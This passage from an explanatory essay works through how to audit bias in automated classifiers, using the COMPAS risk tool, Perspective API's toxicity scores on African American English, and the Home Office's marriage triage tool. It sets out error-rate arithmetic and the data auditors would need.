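If 60% of flagged people reoffend (precision) in each of two groups with base rates of 50% and 40%, and the classifier flags 60% of the reoffenders in each (recall), its false positive rates must be 40% and 27%. With a single cut-off, a classifier usually flags a smaller share of the reoffenders in the lower-risk group. If recall there is only 50% and precision is still 60%, that group's false positive rate falls to 22%, little more than half of the other's. When base rates differ, a classifier that produces both true and false positives can't have the same precision, recall and false positive rate in both groups.

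To try to rule out other explanations, Angwin and colleagues at ProPublica also adjusted for criminal history, later offenses, age and sex, and found black defendants 45% more likely to get a higher risk score. This doesn't prove a double standard, because people with the same later record may have had quite different chances of reoffending. For example, a defendant with a 20% chance and another with a 60% chance may both commit no new offense.

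Similarly, Northpointe's defense is limited because equal reoffending rates among flagged people don't prove that the tool applied the same cut-off to every group, for the same reasons that outcome tests are unreliable. Both sides also judged the tool by arrests and charges, which can overstate crime in heavily policed groups. The arithmetic shows that the unequal error rates could arise without a double standard, but they could still have harmed the people wrongly flagged.

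### Comment filters and dialect

Bias is harder to detect in toxicity classifiers, which websites use to hide abusive comments, because people disagree about which comments are toxic. Bias here means that equally toxic comments get different labels depending on who wrote them or which group they mention.

Most research concerns Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw that gives each comment a score from 0 to 1. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) found 241 papers that use or study it. At its peak, the API handled 500 million requests a day, some of them from the comment sections of newspapers such as the *New York Times*.

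Jiang and Vosoughi (2020), in *Not Judging a User by Their Cover*, audited Perspective without any true labels. For each of 3,000 Twitter users, three crowd workers guessed race, age and sex from the user's profile, and the researchers accepted a guess when two workers agreed. They ran up to 3,200 of each user's tweets through Perspective. The scores differed significantly between every pair of racial groups and between eight of ten pairs of age groups, but not between men and women.

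These tests are less convincing than their tiny p-values make them look, because they treat tweets as independent even though one person may have written thousands of them. A few people who swear constantly could therefore produce a "significant" difference for a whole group. The researchers also compared two sets of tweets from the same group, but this check would catch the problem only if the sets came from different people.

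The researchers' reading of the tweets is more informative. A cheerful tweet telling people to stay at home scored 0.95 because it contained a swear word, while one that called immigrants invaders scored 0.47. They concluded that the gaps had more to do with profanity than with race or age as such. If one group swears more among friends, a filter that penalizes every swear word equally will flag that group more often. Whether this counts as bias depends on whether friendly swearing is toxic.

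### Separating language from treatment

A gap in label rates between two groups' comments can come from a difference in what they write or from a difference in how the classifier treats similar comments. If the true labels were known, the rate identity would separate the two exactly. For groups 1 and 2, with a bar for the average of the two groups' values,

label-rate gap = (b₁ − b₂)(t̄ − f̄) + b̄(t₁ − t₂) + (1 − b̄)(f₁ − f₂)

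The first term is due to language, since it disappears when the same share of each group's comments is toxic. The other two are due to treatment and disappear when the error rates are the same for both groups.

Suppose raters consider 10% of group 1's comments toxic and 6% of group 2's. The classifier catches 80% of the toxic comments in both groups, but it wrongly flags 10% of group 1's harmless comments and 5% of group 2's. It therefore flags 17% of group 1's comments and 9.5% of group 2's. Of the 7.5-point gap, 2.9 points come from language (the difference in how often the groups' comments are toxic) and 4.6 from treatment (the difference in how often the classifier wrongly flags harmless comments).

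Suppose that other raters, who know how group 1 speaks, consider half of its supposedly toxic comments harmless, including half of those the classifier flagged. The predicted-label rates stay the same, but the false positive rate for group 1 rises to 13.7%. Treatment now accounts for 8.2 points, and language for −0.7.

| | Language | Treatment | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First raters | 2.9 points | 4.6 points | 7.5 points |
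| Raters who know the dialect | −0.7 points | 8.2 points | 7.5 points |

Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022), in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, had three groups of people rate the same comments, many of which referred to African American or LGBTQ people. One group identified as African American, another as LGBTQ and the third as neither. The raters' identity had a statistically significant effect on their labels.

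Some studies hold the text fixed, so they don't need a true label. The review *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes a 2019 experiment in which Maarten Sap and colleagues told raters the likely dialect of a tweet. This made the raters significantly less likely to call tweets in African American English offensive. Since the tweets were the same, some of the original labels must have come from how raters reacted to the dialect. Models trained on such labels were up to twice as likely to call tweets in that dialect offensive. The review also cites work in which raters with more racist beliefs were more likely to find African American English toxic and less likely to object to anti-Black language.

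Changing one word in a sentence can also reveal bias. In August 2017, Perspective scored "I am a white man" at 0.66 and "I am a black man" at 0.80, according to Jiang and Vosoughi. Only one word differs, so that word raised the score. Jigsaw traced the problem to its training data, where comments that named certain groups were mostly abusive, and added weight to harmless examples. Jiang and Vosoughi found some improvement by 2020, but many false alarms remained.

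Another approach is to choose text that is almost certainly harmless. Reichert, Qiu and Bayrooti (2019), in *Reading Between the Demographic Lines*, used 1,984 tweets by members of the US House of Representatives that mentioned a group such as Jewish or transgender people, and assumed that none was toxic. If the base rate is zero, the predicted-label rate equals the false positive rate, so counting the flagged tweets is enough to measure it. The result depends on that assumption, which may be too favorable to politicians. The method also measures how a classifier treats comments *about* groups, not comments *by* their members.

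In the main data, 14.9% of comments that mentioned a group were toxic, compared with 6.8% of the others, so even a classifier with equal error rates on both would flag a higher share of the comments that mentioned a group.

Comparing average scores is less informative than comparing predicted-label rates. Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, found that a widely used open model scored text in African American English 1.8 times as toxic on average as text in standard English. But websites act on scores above a cut-off, and averages don't show how many comments exceed it. If the averages were 0.18 and 0.10 and every comment scored below 0.5, a site that blocked comments above 0.5 would block none. With the same averages, if the two groups' scores didn't overlap, a cut-off between them would block every comment from one group and none from the other. Ghimire makes a similar point with an interactive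 tool that lets users set the cut-off.

### Where the comment filters stand now

The disparities are well established. An auditor can measure how much more often Perspective flags a dialect, but can't tell whether the raters, their instructions or the choice of comments caused the difference. Hartmann and colleagues point out that Jigsaw never documented who labeled its training data or exactly what instructions they followed.

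The service also changed without notice. When other researchers ran an old collection of test prompts through a later version, the label changed from toxic to non-toxic for about 10,000 prompts and the other way for 232, reducing the number labeled toxic by 49%. Audits from different years may therefore describe quite different classifiers.

Perspective will shut down on December 31, 2026, and Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* offers users no help in moving to another tool. Hartmann's team has published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts so that auditors can still study the classifier after it shuts down.

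The replacements for Perspective have some of the same problems. Detoxify, the most popular open alternative, was trained on Jigsaw's data, and its documentation warns of bias against vulnerable minorities. OpenAI can change its moderation service without changing the service's name, as Jigsaw did with Perspective. Newer models such as Llama Guard let the user write the definition of harmful content. This makes the standard visible, but each website can use a different one, and the results of an audit under one definition may not hold under another.

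### The marriage triage again

Outsiders know much less about the Home Office's marriage tool than about these systems. The tool gave red ratings to between 20% and 25% of couples of some nationalities and to about 10% of couples with an Indian partner. "Bias" here means a violation of equalized odds, so the tool is biased if genuine couples of some nationalities are more likely to be investigated than genuine couples of others.

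The Greek and Bulgarian rates are based on fewer than 500 marriages, so sampling error matters. A red rate of 20% has a margin of error of about 4 points with 400 couples and about 8 points with 100.

The most useful extra fact is the ministry's finding that only 1.2% of referrals were shams. When the true label is rare, nearly everyone with the predicted label is a false positive, so the label rate almost determines the false positive rate. If a group's predicted-label rate is p and its base rate is at most B, then

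(p − B)/(1 − B) ≤ false positive rate ≤ p/(1 − B)

provided p is at least B. Suppose that no more than 5% of the marriages of any nationality are shams, which is about four times the official overall figure. With a red rate of 20%, between 15.8% and 21.1% of genuine couples get a red rating. With a red rate of 10%, it is between 5.3% and 10.5%. The ranges don't overlap, so genuine couples in the first group would face a higher risk of investigation.

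This makes the tool look much worse than the graph alone does, but it depends on the 5% limit. The ministry's figures can't confirm that limit because they aren't broken down by nationality and leave out any sham marriages the ministry missed. Even if the limit holds, the result wouldn't prove a double standard, since the tool could be applying the same cut-off to couples who differ in age gap or travel history.

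### What the extra information made possible

| System | Known besides label rates | What that supports | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| pymetrics | The position behind each application | Large gaps in particular jobs, hidden by pooling | Whether rejected people would have done the job well |
| COMPAS | New charges within two years | Unequal error rates, judged by those charges | Whether charges reflect crime equally in both groups |
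| Perspective | The text, and scores for altered versions of it | Certain words raise scores by themselves | How much of the dialect gap is wrongful |
| Home Office tool | The overall share of referrals judged to be shams | Unequal false positive rates, if shams are rare in every nationality | The share of shams in each nationality |

Filling most of these gaps would take different kinds of data, not more of the same. For pymetrics, job performance records for a few thousand people, including some whom the classifiers rejected, would help a great deal, while a hundred million more applications would still leave job performance unknown. For the Home Office tool, thorough investigations of a few hundred randomly chosen couples from each nationality would be more useful than red rates for every year since 2019. The samples would have to include couples rated green, and the investigators should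 not know the ratings.

Researchers depend largely on the organization that runs the system for such information. pymetrics shared its records voluntarily, under an agreement that let it remove only confidential information from the resulting paper. The researchers' access ended on December 31, 2025. Bommasani and colleagues worry that their findings will discourage other vendors from sharing theirs, and suggest that lawmakers consider requiring access for researchers, as the European Union already does for very large online platforms.
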